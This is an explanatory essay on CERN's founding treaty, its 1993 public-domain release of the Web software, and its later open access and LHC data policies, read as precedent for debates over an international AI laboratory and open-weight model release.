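# CERN's open science record and the World Wide Web as arguments for open AI

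## What CERN's founding treaty requires (1953)

CERN's founding treaty, the CERN Convention of 1 July 1953, bars the laboratory from military work and obliges it to make its results public. CERN, the European Organization for Nuclear Research, is a particle physics laboratory on the Swiss-French border near Geneva. Its member states, nearly all of them European, pay for it and govern it through a council in which each has one vote. Physicists found the Higgs boson there in 2012. The World Wide Web began there, and CERN gave away the Web's software in 1993.

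People who propose a "CERN for AI" want an international, publicly funded AI laboratory like CERN, with governments pooling money for computers and staff. Chatham House, a London policy institute, lists Gary Marcus, a scientist, and Ian Hogarth, who chaired Britain's AI Safety Institute, among the supporters. Some supporters want the laboratory to build AI systems, while others want to limit it to safety research. Its release policy is in dispute because CERN's example seems to favour releasing everything, but nobody can recall a powerful model once people have downloaded it. Chatham House also reports a worry that if a central institution held copies of the leading companies' models, those models could spread before anyone had tested them adequately.

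Three terms recur in that dispute. Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns in training, and anyone who has both the weights and the code to run them can use the model without its maker's help. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whether or not its training data and code are public. Open-source AI is a stricter term, which also requires releasing the code and enough information about the training data for others to study, change and share the AI. A physicist publishing the mass of a particle doesn't have to choose between such degrees of openness, which is a good reason to read CERN's treaty closely before applying it to AI.

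### Why European states founded the laboratory

Lew Kowarski, a physicist who directed one of CERN's planning groups, described its origin in *An account of the origin and beginnings of CERN* (1961). He wrote that CERN brought together scientists, who were looking for a way to get machines that no single European country would pay for, and statesmen, who were looking for joint projects that would make European unity tangible.

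Scientists worried that physicists would leave Europe. The French diplomat François de Rose (2014) recalled in *Origins* that Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the American wartime bomb laboratory, told him it would be "fundamentally unhealthy" if Europeans had to go to the United States or the Soviet Union to do research. CERN's history page, *Where did it all begin?*, likewise gives the loss of scientists to America and the wish for unity as the founders' motives.

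Unity meant bringing in West Germany. The American physicist Isidor Rabi proposed regional laboratories to UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, in Florence in June 1950, and named West Germany as a possible member. The historian John Krige argues in Physics Today (2004) that membership would let German physics recover within an intergovernmental body that kept it to non-military research.

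Public fear was also a factor. De Rose recalled that after Hiroshima people were afraid of science, especially nuclear science. Opponents of the laboratory in Geneva forced a referendum, warning that it could produce dangerous emissions, be bombed in a future war and damage Swiss neutrality. Supporters replied that the research would serve science and had no military purpose. The canton's voters accepted the laboratory by 16,539 votes to 7,332 on 28 and 29 June 1953, according to the Archives de la commune de Meyrin's *1954 : le CERN s'installe à Meyrin* (2023). The Convention opened for signature two days later, so its ban on military work repeated an assurance that local voters had just heard.

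Before anyone drafted a duty to publish, the founders had also deliberately chosen a field with comparatively little need for secrecy. Kowarski wrote that atomic energy attracted both public money and security restrictions. High-energy physics, the study of particles in powerful accelerators, was close enough to atomic research to benefit national programmes but far enough from uranium fission to escape the restrictions. For similar reasons, Rabi insisted that the laboratory should have no reactor, because he expected reactors to lead governments back to pursuing their own interests.

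### The date of the Convention

The Convention is dated 1 July 1953 and came into force on 29 September 1954. Some accounts put it a year too early, including CERN Courier (2022), the laboratory's magazine, which placed the signing "at UNESCO in 1952". CVCE (2012), a research centre on European integration, records that European states signed a provisional agreement in Geneva on 15 February 1952 to plan a laboratory.

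On 28 July 1953, a British minister told Parliament in a written answer that ten countries had signed the treaty and two more would do so soon (Hansard, 1953), although CERN (2014) commemorated the 1 July ceremony as the day twelve founding states signed. The treaty stayed open for signature until the end of 1953.

### Reading Article II

Article II sets out CERN's purposes. Its first paragraph commits the organisation to nuclear research "of a pure scientific and fundamental character". The two provisions that matter for the AI debate are in the next sentence. CERN is to have "no concern with work for military requirements", and it must see that the results of its "experimental and theoretical work" are "published or otherwise made generally available". The sentence is the same in the UK Foreign Office's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1960),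 which reproduces the original, and in CERN's own text of the *Convention* (1953), which includes the 1971 amendments to the list of machines CERN could build.

Both obligations fall on CERN itself, which the treaty calls "the Organization". Member states remain free to do military research at home, and Britain had tested an atomic bomb nine months before it signed. Under Article III, governments should help the exchange of scientific information, but each may withhold from CERN whatever it considers contrary to its security interests.

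Governments also control enforcement. Under Article XI, a dispute between member states over the treaty's meaning goes to the International Court of Justice if CERN's Council cannot settle it and the states do not agree on another way to resolve it. The Convention gives no comparable recourse to an outside scientist who thinks CERN is withholding a result. But every member state must accept an amendment in writing, so a majority of the Council cannot remove the duty to publish on its own.

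What counts as a result is harder to settle. "Experimental and theoretical" is the ordinary division in physics between people who measure and people who calculate. The duty to publish could cover only findings, such as a measured particle mass or a new calculation, or it could also cover the data, equipment designs and computer programs CERN produces along the way. The Convention does not mention data, designs or programs in that duty. It also does not specify whether a measurement by a visiting team is a result of CERN's own work, although visitors now carry out most of the experiments there.

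The copyright notice in Kowarski's 1961 CERN report gives some idea of how the laboratory understood its obligations. CERN prohibited reprinting the text without written permission but claimed no property rights in any patentable invention the report described. It offered such inventions for free use to research institutions and manufacturers, and kept the right to oppose anyone else who tried to patent them. So CERN could regard a text as published while controlling its reproduction, and it was already giving away technology that the narrow reading of Article II would have let it keep.

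CERN Courier's *CERN's ultimate act of openness* (2019) calls the 1993 release of the Web software "arguably" a consequence of the Convention's openness requirement, and that qualification is about right. The release suited the treaty's purpose, and the treaty did not prohibit it. But on the narrow reading, CERN could have published a paper describing the Web, withheld the code and still complied. An AI laboratory with the same clause in its charter could likewise publish its methods and test scores but withhold the model weights. Anyone who wants the clause to require release of the weights would have to defend the broad reading or write a more specific clause.

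"Otherwise made generally available" is even looser. It sets no deadline, prescribes no particular channel, and does not require free access or permission to reuse the material. According to the same CERN Courier article, openness in CERN's early years mostly meant publication in scientific journals. A report circulated only among member governments, however, would hardly count as "generally" available.

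SESAME, a later laboratory, borrowed CERN's sentence on publishing results and made its latitude explicit. It is a research centre in Jordan that produces intense light for experiments, with members from across the Middle East and beyond. Under the *Statutes of the International Centre for Synchrotron-Light for Experimental Science and Applications*, results "shall be ultimately published or otherwise made generally available". The added "ultimately" openly allows for delay, which CERN's text allows only implicitly, by setting no time limit. SESAME's governing council must also adopt rules on intellectual property and industrial interests. The centre may not undertake "classified work for military purposes or other secret research", which rules out secrecy more directly than CERN's wording does.

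### How the military bar and the duty to publish fit together

The Convention bars CERN from military work, but it also requires CERN to publish its results, so anyone can read them, including armies. It does not restrict what readers may do with published results. If a defence ministry uses a finding from a CERN paper, neither the ministry nor CERN has broken a rule.

Officials in the 1950s understood that open science could contribute to weapons programmes. Krige quotes Alan Waterman, director of the US National Science Foundation, who told a government commission in 1952 that some of America's most vital weapons, including radar and the atomic bomb, had come from open, unclassified research abroad. Waterman was testifying about immigration, not CERN, but Krige discusses the remark alongside American support for the laboratory. President Truman had backed the hydrogen bomb a few months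 before Rabi went to Florence, and the physicist Edward Teller wanted at least a quarter of US physicists on war work. If Europeans kept doing basic research in the open, Americans could use it.

De Rose's recollections suggest why the founders put the two provisions side by side. He wrote that military use of physics had brought secrecy and cut research centres off from one another, and that CERN's statutes took the opposite approach. Secret weapons work is hard to do in a laboratory that must publish, and without military customers the laboratory has less reason to withhold results. The arrangement depends on particle physics being far from any usable weapon. Excluding the military does much less to make publication safe when a published result can itself cause serious harm, which is a difficulty in applying CERN's example to AI.

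### How CERN applies the military bar today

John Ellis, a physicist at King's College London, gives the fullest recent account in his chapter on CERN in *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses at universities*, by Altmann, Amaldi and colleagues (2025). A civil clause is an institution's commitment to do only civilian research. Ellis points out that the French text, which has equal authority with the English, is plainer: CERN "s'abstient de toute activité à fins militaires" (refrains from any activity for military purposes). A test of purpose is narrower than a test of potential use, so a magnet or detector built for physics complies even if an army could use it.

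Ellis writes that, to his knowledge, CERN has always applied the rule strictly, and that it has turned away partners because of their military work. He once accompanied a CERN Director-General to a meeting about a new collaboration. The meeting ended early after the hosts revealed that they worked on military lasers. Talks with another prospective partner ended after CERN's checks showed that the partner worked on ballistic missiles. Some of CERN's existing partners do military research, but they have fences across their campuses, and CERN works only with the people on the civilian side. Ellis sees the duty to publish as a second obstacle to working with military institutes, since CERN insists on open-access publication of its research.

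CERN's cooperation agreements with non-member countries add a restriction that the Convention lacks, specifying that those countries will use the results of the cooperation only for non-military purposes. This binds the partners who sign but doesn't restrict the general reader. Ellis concedes that CERN can hardly check the conduct of all its visitors, who number about 12,000 and come from more than 100 countries. He wrote the chapter to defend civil clauses, and he doesn't name the institutes or the Director-General in his stories, so it is better evidence of how CERN insiders understand the rule than of how consistently CERN has enforced it.

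The Soviet Union and its allies set up the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR) in Dubna, north of Moscow, in 1956 as their counterpart to CERN. Under Article 4 of the *Charter of the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research* (1999), its results "can be used only for peaceful purposes". On paper, this goes further than CERN's treaty because it covers what people do with a result after it leaves the laboratory. But the Charter creates no body to check how anyone uses the results. It also lists publication among the institute's activities without making it an unconditional duty, and encourages the institute to raise money by passing applied research to industry.

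Much of Dubna's industry makes weapons. In *Scientific Research as a Weapon in Russia's Hybrid War in Europe*, Hryn'ova (2026) argues that JINR has trained specialists and developed technology for the town's arms makers, including the Raduga bureau, which designs cruise missiles that Russia has fired at Ukrainian cities. Ukraine sanctioned JINR on 8 August 2025. Hryn'ova uses published research plans, news items and sanctions databases. These sources are good evidence of ties between JINR and the factories, but weaker evidence for her claim that cooperation with JINR made rapid improvements in the missiles possible.

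The case also tests Ellis's description of CERN's own practice. CERN ended its cooperation with Russian institutes in late 2024, but its Council had decided that June to extend the separate agreement with JINR, as Swissinfo reported. In 2025, Altmann and colleagues described the cooperation with JINR as continuing under restrictive conditions. In Dubna, the Volga is a barrier of sorts between JINR on the right bank and Raduga on the left, but if Hryn'ova is right, staff training and joint projects still link the two.

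## How CERN gave away the Web (1992–1995)

CERN planned to charge for the World Wide Web despite Article II of the Convention. Tim Berners-Lee, a software engineer at the laboratory, had proposed the Web in 1989 as a way of linking documents held on different computers. In January 1993 he and a colleague submitted a price list for some of the Web software. Just over three months later, CERN gave up all its rights to the core software.

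### From a price list to the public domain

The colleague was Robert Cailliau, a CERN engineer, who told the story for the release's twentieth anniversary in *Twenty years of a free and open www*. He recalled that the world had fewer than 50 web servers, the computers that store pages and send them to readers, in 1992, when he and Berners-Lee were wondering how to spread the system. CERN owned the rights, and universities at the time were patenting their inventions to make money. The two men considered charging a royalty on every installation, or buying the Web from CERN for a lump sum and starting a company. Cailliau preferred the company. When Berners-Lee asked whether he wanted to be rich, he said it would help.

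The software was already free to download, as Berners-Lee had announced on 6 August 1991. According to iRights.info's *The World Wide Web*, CERN's managers had suggested charging 100 to 200 Swiss francs per package, then decided there were too few users to cover the cost of collecting the money. It was still unclear what people could do with the code and whether CERN would charge them later.

In *World-Wide Web distribution conditions*, dated 22 January, Berners-Lee and Cailliau (1993) submitted draft terms that would have settled both points. The Web would be free for particle physicists everywhere, academic institutes in CERN's member states, and anyone who used it to publish free information on the internet. A company using it only internally would pay 500 ECU (the European Currency Unit, forerunner of the euro) for a single licence, or 25,000 for a site of up to 500 users. A firm building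 the Web into its own products could pay a fifth of CERN's development cost, share the source code of a related product, or lend CERN a programmer for six months. CERN's browsers for NeXT and Macintosh computers would cost 50 ECU per workstation. The scheme excluded military users.

In the draft, a text-only browser, a basic server and a library of shared code were to be free for everyone under licences from the GNU project, which the American programmer Richard Stallman had started to promote free software. The browser and server were to come under the General Public License (GPL), a copyleft licence that lets anyone use, change and pass on a program but requires whoever distributes a changed version to give its users the same freedoms. The library was to come under a looser GNU licence, which lets programs released on other terms use the library.

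CERN released the same three pieces in April, but without the copyleft condition. The History of the Web's *The web's most important decision* attributes the change to the University of Minnesota's announcement in February 1993 of licence fees for some commercial users of Gopher, a rival system that was then more popular than the Web. Berners-Lee had been discussing an open-source licence with CERN, but after the announcement he asked for no restrictions at all. According to iRights.info, CERN dropped the GNU licence for a similar reason, fearing that large computer companies would ignore the Web if they saw any licensing risk.

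Preparing the legal document took Cailliau about six months. CERN's Legal Service had never handled such a case and had to study examples from elsewhere, and CERN belonged to some twenty states. He also needed the signatures of at least two directors. He and Berners-Lee had probably not settled on the public domain when the legal work began. In Cailliau's account, that choice came first, but six months before the signing was the end of October 1992, and the draft with prices and GNU licences dates from January 1993.

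### What CERN released

Walter Hoogland, CERN's Director of Research, and Helmut Weber, its Director of Administration, signed the declaration on 30 April 1993, as Dinmore (2023) recounts in *30 years of a free and open Web*. It placed three items in the public domain, the status of a work in which no one holds or enforces intellectual property rights:

- the basic "line-mode" client, a text-only browser that could run on almost any computer
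- the basic server, the program that sends pages to readers
- the library of common code, which programmers could build into browsers and servers of their own

CERN gave up all intellectual property rights to this code, both the source that programmers edit and the binary form that computers run. Anyone could use, copy, change and redistribute it, but CERN offered no warranty. The declaration did not include the NeXT and Macintosh browsers from the January price list.

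The directors said they aimed to further "compatibility, common practices, and standards in networking and computer supported collaboration". Berners-Lee (1993) explained this in *World-Wide Web Software Put Into Public Domain*, an announcement he sent to mailing lists a week later. By then people in many countries had written more than 14 browsers. If they all used the same free code to handle the Web's protocols (the rules by which browsers and servers communicate), their programs would work together and nobody would have to write that code from scratch. According to CERN's Web newsletter that month, developers would otherwise each write the code again and make incompatible mistakes.

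In the next sentence of the declaration, CERN states that the release "does not constitute a precedent to be applied to any other CERN copyright software". Berners-Lee repeated the point in his announcement. The directors were making an exception, and they kept CERN's freedom to charge for its next program or withhold it. The release is a good example of what a public laboratory can choose to do with its software, but it is poor evidence that CERN had a policy of giving software away or felt obliged to do so. The laboratory also made little of the decision at the time. Dimou (2023), in *IT Historical Narratives*, a collection of notes on computing at CERN, records that the annual report for 1993 does not mention it.

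### Why CERN did it

Cailliau wrote that free release followed "the spirit of the CERN Convention" and the laboratory's usual way of passing on technology. He also said that he and Berners-Lee were more interested in making something useful than in getting rich. There is no reason to doubt him, but the Convention can have been only a mild influence. The declaration does not cite it, and whoever drafted the January price list cannot have believed that Article II required free release.

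The Web was also a poor product to sell. Cailliau recalled that they had nothing patentable, only standards and a few programs, "nothing shining". It would have competed with several well-developed information networks, and few people outside universities had heard of the internet. CERN also needed its staff for other work. *An eye-witness report on how the WWW came about* (2013) links the early decision on free access to CERN's shortage of resources while it was seeking approval for the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the accelerator that later produced the Higgs boson.

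The fear of putting companies off had some basis. In Meshed Insights' *WWW* (2013), a former IBM employee recalled that his team had a web page for its project and considered using Gopher too. Gopher was harder to set up, and the team worried that running a server might require a licence. This is one man's memory after twenty years, but IBM was the kind of company CERN was afraid of losing. In a 2025 article quoted by Willison (2025), Berners-Lee argued more broadly that the Web had to be free because it could hold everything only if everyone was able and willing to use it.

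Mark Fischetti, who co-wrote Berners-Lee's book about the Web, emphasises a different fear in Scientific American's *The World Wide Web Became Free 20 Years Ago Today*. He writes that the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) at the University of Illinois, which had developed the Mosaic browser, was trying to monopolise the Web as a commercial product. Berners-Lee and CERN expected hundreds of independent developers with free access to the code to stay ahead of any one company. This defence was a gamble, because a company can take public-domain code, improve it in private and sell the result.

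Of these motives, only the worry about licence terms explains why CERN chose the public domain over the GPL. The GPL would also have made the code free, and would have made it much harder for anyone to turn it into a proprietary product. The managers probably agreed because the sales prospects were weak.

### Whether free release made the Web succeed

In a statement that Dimou reproduces, Berners-Lee called the royalty-free release "crucial to the Web's existence" because companies and individuals would not have invested in the technology without it. James Gillies of CERN, quoted in OSNews' *twenty years ago the web was donated to mankind*, thinks that without the release there would have been "web-like things" owned by Microsoft, Apple or others, and no single open standard. These claims can't be tested directly, so the usual evidence is what happened to Gopher.

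Gopher let people find files across the internet by picking from menus. A small team at the University of Minnesota released it in April 1991, and for the next two years it was far more popular than the Web. MinnPost's *The rise and fall of the Gopher protocol* (2016) reports that users who had contributed code for free felt betrayed when the university asked for-profit users to pay hundreds or thousands of dollars, depending on their business. The team replied that the university was cutting budgets and needed something in return for its spending. Bob Alberti, one of the programmers, said the episode "socially killed Gopher". The university did not put the software under the GPL until September 2000, according to Wikipedia's *Gopher (protocol)*.

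Cailliau remembered that Gopher's use "stagnated" once the university asked for royalties. The traffic figures do not bear that out, at least for the first year. Gray (1996), in *Web Growth Summary*, combined his own counts of websites with statistics from NSFNET, then the main backbone of the internet in the United States:

| Date | Websites | Web's share of NSFNET traffic | Gopher's share |
|---|---|---|---|
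| June 1993 | 130 | 0.5% | 1.6% |
| December 1993 | 623 | 2.2% | 3.0% |
| June 1994 | 2,738 | 6.1% | 3.7% |
| December 1994 | 10,022 | 16.0% | 3.6% |
| March 1995 | no count | 23.9% | 2.5% |

Gopher's share more than doubled in the year to June 1994, well after the university announced the fee, and fell only after the Web had overtaken it. In *Where Have all the Gophers Gone?*, a study of the rivalry, Lee reports that Gopher traffic grew by 997% in 1993. He also warns that such statistics overstate the Web's use, because a web page with pictures sends far more data than a Gopher menu.

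Lee thinks the fee still drove developers away from Gopher, which would take time to show up in traffic. He quotes Berners-Lee's recollection that rumours of licensing "provoked a general re-evaluation" of Gopher. He thinks people objected to the university distinguishing between educational and commercial users while outsiders were still helping to develop the system. He doesn't think they objected to commerce itself, since other internet tools of the period, including Mosaic, were also commercial.

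The Web's growth shows no jump in April 1993, although a CERN timeline describes an "immediate effect" on its spread. Berners-Lee's announcement reported that traffic on CERN's server had already been more than doubling every four months for two years. *The World Wide Web* (Berners-Lee, 1996) reports that the load on that server rose tenfold a year from 1991 to 1994, so steadily that no particular date stood out. One server is a narrow measure, and the number of websites did grow almost fivefold in the second half of 1993. But Mosaic was spreading in the same months, so the effect of CERN's decision can't be separated from Mosaic's in that count.

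NCSA had put Mosaic online early in 1993, before CERN signed its public-domain declaration, so Mosaic's developers had not needed the declaration to start work. Mosaic probably did more than any other program to popularise the Web. It showed pictures inside the text, and by 1994 people were downloading 1,600 copies a day. In *About WWW*, Cailliau (1995) thought it primitive compared with the original NeXT browser, but wrote that colour pictures gave the Web "a boost it had not derived from anything else". Mosaic could also open Gopher menus, so Gopher's users lost little by switching.

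The Web's design also helped. Earlier systems of linked documents usually kept all their links in a central database. Berners-Lee did without one, accepting that some links would break, so anyone could set up a server and link to any page without asking permission. Gopher administrators had to maintain menus separately from the documents. Gopher's developers, never more than six in the core team, were also answering the university's computer help line. Modem speeds doubled in 1994, which shortened the wait for pictures.

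Lee concludes that no single cause is enough of an explanation, and the evidence supports him. Gopher's experience is decent evidence that charging for a young network standard drives developers away when a free rival exists. It is less relevant to the choice CERN faced between January and April 1993, because the January draft would also have made the three core pieces free, with a copyleft condition.

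### Keeping the copyright from 1994

CERN soon reconsidered releasing its Web software into the public domain. François Flückiger took over the Web team when Berners-Lee left for the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1994. Smith and Flückiger write in *Licensing the Web* that CERN had by then become more aware of the risk that someone could take code nobody owned and treat it as their own property. On 15 November, Fluckiger (1994) announced in *Distribution of CERN WWW software* that new versions would stay free of charge but CERN would keep the copyright. He said this would prevent third parties from making free software proprietary.

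One developer, Tony Sanders, answered the next day, "It's either free or it's restricted." He suspected that CERN was about to start charging. Flückiger's CERN slides, *CS Group and the Internet*, include Sanders's reply and the text of the licence. The licence allowed anyone to use, copy, change and distribute the software without payment, provided they credited CERN. It was permissive, so people who changed the software could release the result on their own terms.

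Flückiger had therefore promised more than the licence provided. A company could still put CERN's code into a closed product as long as it credited CERN. CERN had secured recognition and kept ownership of the original, and the new terms did not visibly harm the Web. The Web's share of NSFNET traffic rose by half between December 1994 and March 1995, although by then the Web was probably too big for a copyright notice to put companies off.

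Smith and Flückiger write that CERN turned to copyleft because it came to see permissive licences as leaving room for subtler kinds of appropriation and giving users too little reason to share their improvements. In 2012, a CERN task force recommended in its *OSL TF Final Report Main Volume* that software developed solely by CERN should normally carry the GPL, with the looser LGPL available for libraries when rapid adoption was the main goal. That is close to what Berners-Lee and Cailliau had drafted in January 1993. Later CERN slides describe the 2012 advice as "a bit ageing" and report that many projects have chosen permissive licences. When CERN Courier asked in 2019 whether CERN would give the Web away again, knowing what it had become, the answer was yes, but under a modern open-source licence.

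### The handover to the World Wide Web Consortium

Free code could not by itself keep the Web compatible, because anyone could change the software so that it would not work with other programs. Berners-Lee wrote in 1996 that the industry had worried since 1992 about the Web's standards breaking apart. He responded by founding the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), in which competing companies agree on common specifications. CERN's *A short history of the Web* dates its founding at MIT to 1994, while CERN's *Archives of the World Wide Web, WWW* gives January 1995.

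CERN had meant to be the consortium's European partner and had applied to the European Commission for money. With approval of the LHC in sight, it decided that further Web development was outside its main mission. The French computing institute INRIA took its place in April 1995. The server software covered by the 1994 licence was CERN's last release of Web software, and in July 1995 MIT issued the next version under a similar permissive licence. By August 1996 the consortium had around 150 members, including all the major developers of Web technology.

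Cailliau had seen the centre of Web development moving to America. In his 1995 article he asked whether Europe would keep producing the important ideas but end up buying everything from a US software company. He blamed Europe's slowness in exploiting its inventions, not CERN's decision to give the Web away.

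## What CERN publishes and what it holds back (2011–2026)

CERN's directors said in 1993 that giving away the Web software set no precedent, but since 2011 the laboratory has adopted standing rules on sharing its papers, hardware designs, data and software. The rules are strictest for papers, which must be free to read as soon as they appear. Data from the LHC can stay private for years, and CERN has no plans to release the full raw data.

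### Papers and the SCOAP3 scheme

CERN's open access policy, which dates from 2014, requires the laboratory's own authors to make all their peer-reviewed research articles free to read. A revision announced in May 2021 confirmed the default licence as CC-BY, a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone copy, adapt and reuse an article if they credit its authors. These terms go well beyond what Article II of the Convention requires.

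The policy does not bind visiting scientists, though CERN encourages them to publish on similar terms. It also excludes conference papers because, according to CERN's *Open Access to Publications*, conferences and their publishers vary too much. Compliance is nevertheless high. CERN counted 93% of its papers as openly accessible in 2020, and Gentil-Beccot (2025), who coordinates open access at the laboratory, put the figure for 2023 at 96%.

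Most of the credit goes to SCOAP3, the Sponsoring Consortium for Open Access Publishing in Particle Physics, which CERN hosts. It has more than 3,000 members, made up of libraries, funding agencies and research centres. According to SCOAP3, they pay the money they used to spend on journal subscriptions into a common fund. CERN has a single contract with each publisher and uses the fund to pay for the articles published. In return, the publisher reduces or drops its subscription charges. Authors pay nothing and keep their copyright. Each country contributes in proportion to its scientific output.

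The consortium limits costs by agreeing on a maximum yearly payment for each journal. From 2025 to 2027, it also adjusts payments according to how well publishers support open science. SCOAP3 (2025) counted 75,004 articles funded between 2014 and 2024, more than 90% of the output in high-energy physics.

SCOAP3 could fund open access to papers because libraries were already paying for the journals. Public copies of LHC data had no such existing funding, and the cost of storing and explaining the data has shaped CERN's rules on it.

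### Hardware and software

The CERN Open Hardware Licence of 2011 applies the idea of open-source software to physical equipment. Anyone who receives a circuit diagram or mechanical design under the licence may study it, change it and pass it on. The licence sets the terms for designs that CERN decides to publish, but does not oblige it to publish any particular design. A team whose design might be useful elsewhere should ask CERN's knowledge transfer group which licence to use, and the designs go into a public repository.

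The Open Science Policy, which the Director-General approved on 1 October 2022, brought the existing rules together. In it, CERN (2022) commits itself to "requiring" open access to publications but only to "encouraging and facilitating" the sharing of data and analysis software. Software in general is to be open source "wherever possible", but people must be able to analyse the experiments' physics data with open-source software.

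### How officials trace the policies to the Convention

CERN officials regularly trace these rules to the 1953 treaty. Gentil-Beccot and Dahlkemper (2025) opened a talk on open science with the treaty's sentence on publishing results. Eckhard Elsen, CERN's research director when the data policy came out, said the treaty had "already asserted" the commitment to open science (EPS, *CERN announces new open data policy in support of open science*, 2020, republishing a CERN press release).

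Michelangelo Mangano, a CERN theorist who helped write the 2022 policy, went further in *CERN publishes comprehensive open science policy*, telling Dinmore that the Convention implied sharing "not only the results of our research, but also the tools and innovation" behind it. His view is close to the broad reading of Article II.

But in their own wording, the policies only "reflect values" that the Convention enshrines, and none of them describes open data or open software as a treaty obligation. CERN also operated under the Convention for about sixty years before it adopted an open access policy. The rules are less secure than a treaty obligation would be. CERN's own management can approve changes to the Open Science Policy, which it normally reviews every two years, but not to the Convention. A founder of a CERN for AI who wanted a lasting duty to release models would have to put that duty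 in the organization's founding treaty.

### The four levels of LHC data

The four main LHC experiments, ALICE, ATLAS, CMS and LHCb, are international collaborations of up to 3,000 scientists each, with their own governance. A working group from the experiments and CERN's management spent about a year on a common policy, and all four collaborations endorsed it in late 2020. CERN did not order the teams to publish as a way of settling whether the Convention covers visiting teams' measurements.

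In the policy, CERN (2020) sorts data into four levels, from finished papers to the signals that come out of the detectors:

| Level | What it contains | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Published papers and the data supporting them | Open access papers, with extra data at the time of publication |
| 2 | Simplified samples for teaching and outreach | Selected datasets, on a schedule each experiment chooses |
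| 3 | Reconstructed data, in which software has turned detector signals into particles that physicists can analyse | Partial releases after a delay, and the full dataset when the collaboration closes |
| 4 | Raw data, the basic quantities the instruments record | Representative samples at most, if the experiment agrees |

The experiments were already releasing data at the first two levels, so nearly all the negotiation was about level 3. Outsiders need level 3 data to do original research, because level 2 data is too simplified for scientific publication. The experiments release level 3 data with simulated collisions, software, documentation and worked examples. They release it under CC0, a waiver that puts the data as close to the public domain as possible, though users must still cite it.

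The timetable for releasing data is loose. The LHC collects data in runs that last several years, and the experiments "aim to commence" releases within five years of the end of a run. Data from a run's first year can therefore be much more than five years old when it is released. An experiment may also withhold data that its members are still analysing. The firmest commitment is to release the full level 3 dataset when the collaboration closes, but these collaborations last for decades.

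### One run from collision to release

Run 2 of the LHC lasted from 2015 to 2018, so releases should have begun by the end of 2023. CMS opened its first Run 2 data early, in December 2021, according to the dated list in CERN's *News*. ATLAS followed in July 2024 with 65 terabytes of data for research, from collisions in 2015 and 2016.

LHCb, which studies differences between matter and antimatter, took longest of the three. Its Run 1 data, about 800 terabytes in all, ends in 2012. LHCb released a fifth of that data in December 2022 and the rest a year later. It released its Run 2 proton collision data on 22 February 2026, more than seven years after the run ended. The announcement, CERN's *LHCb releases service to access Run II data* (2026), shows a collision from 9 May 2016, almost ten years before the public could study it.

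Outsiders request Run 2 data through a web form, where they choose the particles, dataset and quantities they want. LHCb then produces a custom file for them. The service covers more than four petabytes (4,000 terabytes) of data from both runs. Users no longer need to master the experiment's own software, which the earlier Run 1 release required.

LHCb missed the five-year mark for Run 2, which the policy allows because it only states an aim. In slides on CERN's conference site, the LHCb team said its files were much larger than those of the other experiments and would quickly have filled its storage quota on the public portal. Outsiders would also have needed a lot of help with the software, and the team expected its own knowledge of the older data to start fading "soon". That expected loss of knowledge is a good argument against long delays, because public data is of little use if nobody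 remembers how to read it.

### Why CERN delays or withholds data

The best account of the negotiations comes from Boyd (2023), in *Designing and implementing the LHC Open Data policy at CERN*. Jamie Boyd, a CERN physicist, led the working group, and he grouped the collaborations' objections under four headings:

- **Ownership.** Scientists who had spent years designing, building and running a detector did not want to give up "their" data.
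- **Effort.** Managers feared that people would stop helping to run an experiment if they could analyse its data without contributing.
- **Rigour.** Outsiders might misread the data and announce false discoveries.
- **Resources.** Preparing, documenting and storing public data takes staff and money.

Boyd called the delay "key" to overcoming resistance inside the collaborations. The delay gives the people who built the detector the first chance at discoveries, and time to understand and calibrate the data before anyone else uses it. When the first Run 1 data came out, Sebastian Neubert, who led LHCb's open data project, argued that the public had paid for the data and "therefore the data belongs to society". The policy is a compromise between these positions, since it releases the data to the public after the scientists have had time to use it.

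CERN argues that it should withhold raw data because outsiders could not make sense of it without detailed knowledge of the detector, complex software and enormous computing resources. Even members of a collaboration do not normally have direct access to the raw data, which a central team processes for everyone. Boyd is blunter than the policy, writing that raw data is "not useful" and "will not be released".

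The volume of LHC data limits how much CERN can publish. The public portal held more than five petabytes in May 2026 (Saiz, 2026, *CERN Open Data Portal*), while CERN stores about an exabyte of LHC data, some 200 times as much. That ratio overstates how much scientific content CERN withholds, because reconstruction compresses the data into smaller files that keep much of it. By the end of 2023, outsiders had written about 80 papers using open CMS data, many of them on new physics analyses or machine-learning methods.

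Neither the policy nor Boyd's list includes security among the reasons for holding back data. The policy has no step for checking whether a dataset could help someone cause harm, and data from particle collisions gives little reason for such a check.

The software rules in CERN's plan for carrying out its Open Science Policy do mention security once. If a major piece of software has to stay closed, the reasons "(such as specific security concerns)" should go on record. That phrase could cover anything from protecting CERN's own computers to preventing misuse elsewhere. CERN's *OS Policy* (2023) announced the plan, and a later CERN working draft reproduces the plan's text.

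CERN releases different things on different terms and accepts long delays, but it sorts data by usefulness, cost and the claims of the scientists who collected it. Graded release of AI models would require a laboratory to decide how much to publish by assessing the danger, which CERN's data policy has never required.

### The Large Physics Model

On 15 October 2026, CERN signed a statement of intent with Mistral, a French AI company known for open-weight models, to develop a "Large Physics Model". Reuters' *CERN and Mistral partner to build AI foundation models for physics* (2026) noted that the partners disclosed no timeline or budget.

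At present a chain of specialised programs reconstructs particles from detector signals. The partners want to train a single model on billions of simulated proton collisions to carry out the whole process. CERN says the model would also flag unexpected signals and help evaluate designs for future detectors. An upgrade due to start operating around 2030 will increase the number of collisions tenfold, so CERN has a practical need for better tools.

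Enrica Porcari, CERN's chief information officer, said the partners would develop AI capabilities that can "serve the whole physics community and be shared". She did not say with whom. Inside IT's *Cern und Mistral entwickeln Physik-KI* (2026), a Swiss report published four days later, interpreted this as sharing with physicists, which would be much narrower than letting anyone download the weights. The announcement gives no licence or other terms for the weights, the code or the simulated training data, and neither partner appears to have published any by early December 2026.

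Mistral's other work gives some reason to expect open weights. In December 2026 Mistral announced a model that predicts how cars deform in a crash, trained on 40,000 simulated collisions with obstacles, and said it would release the weights in January 2027. The company also offers to adapt the model to customers' own vehicles, so it could still earn money from the model after releasing the weights. But Mistral made no commitment about the CERN model in that announcement.

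CERN's existing rules favour releasing model weights but do not settle the question. The Open Science Policy does not mention weights, and people could argue over whether they count as software, data or neither. If they are software, CERN should make them open source wherever possible. The data policy may matter more, because experiments are supposed to release level 3 data with the software and simulated samples needed to study it properly. If the new model did the reconstruction, outsiders without the weights could not check that step.

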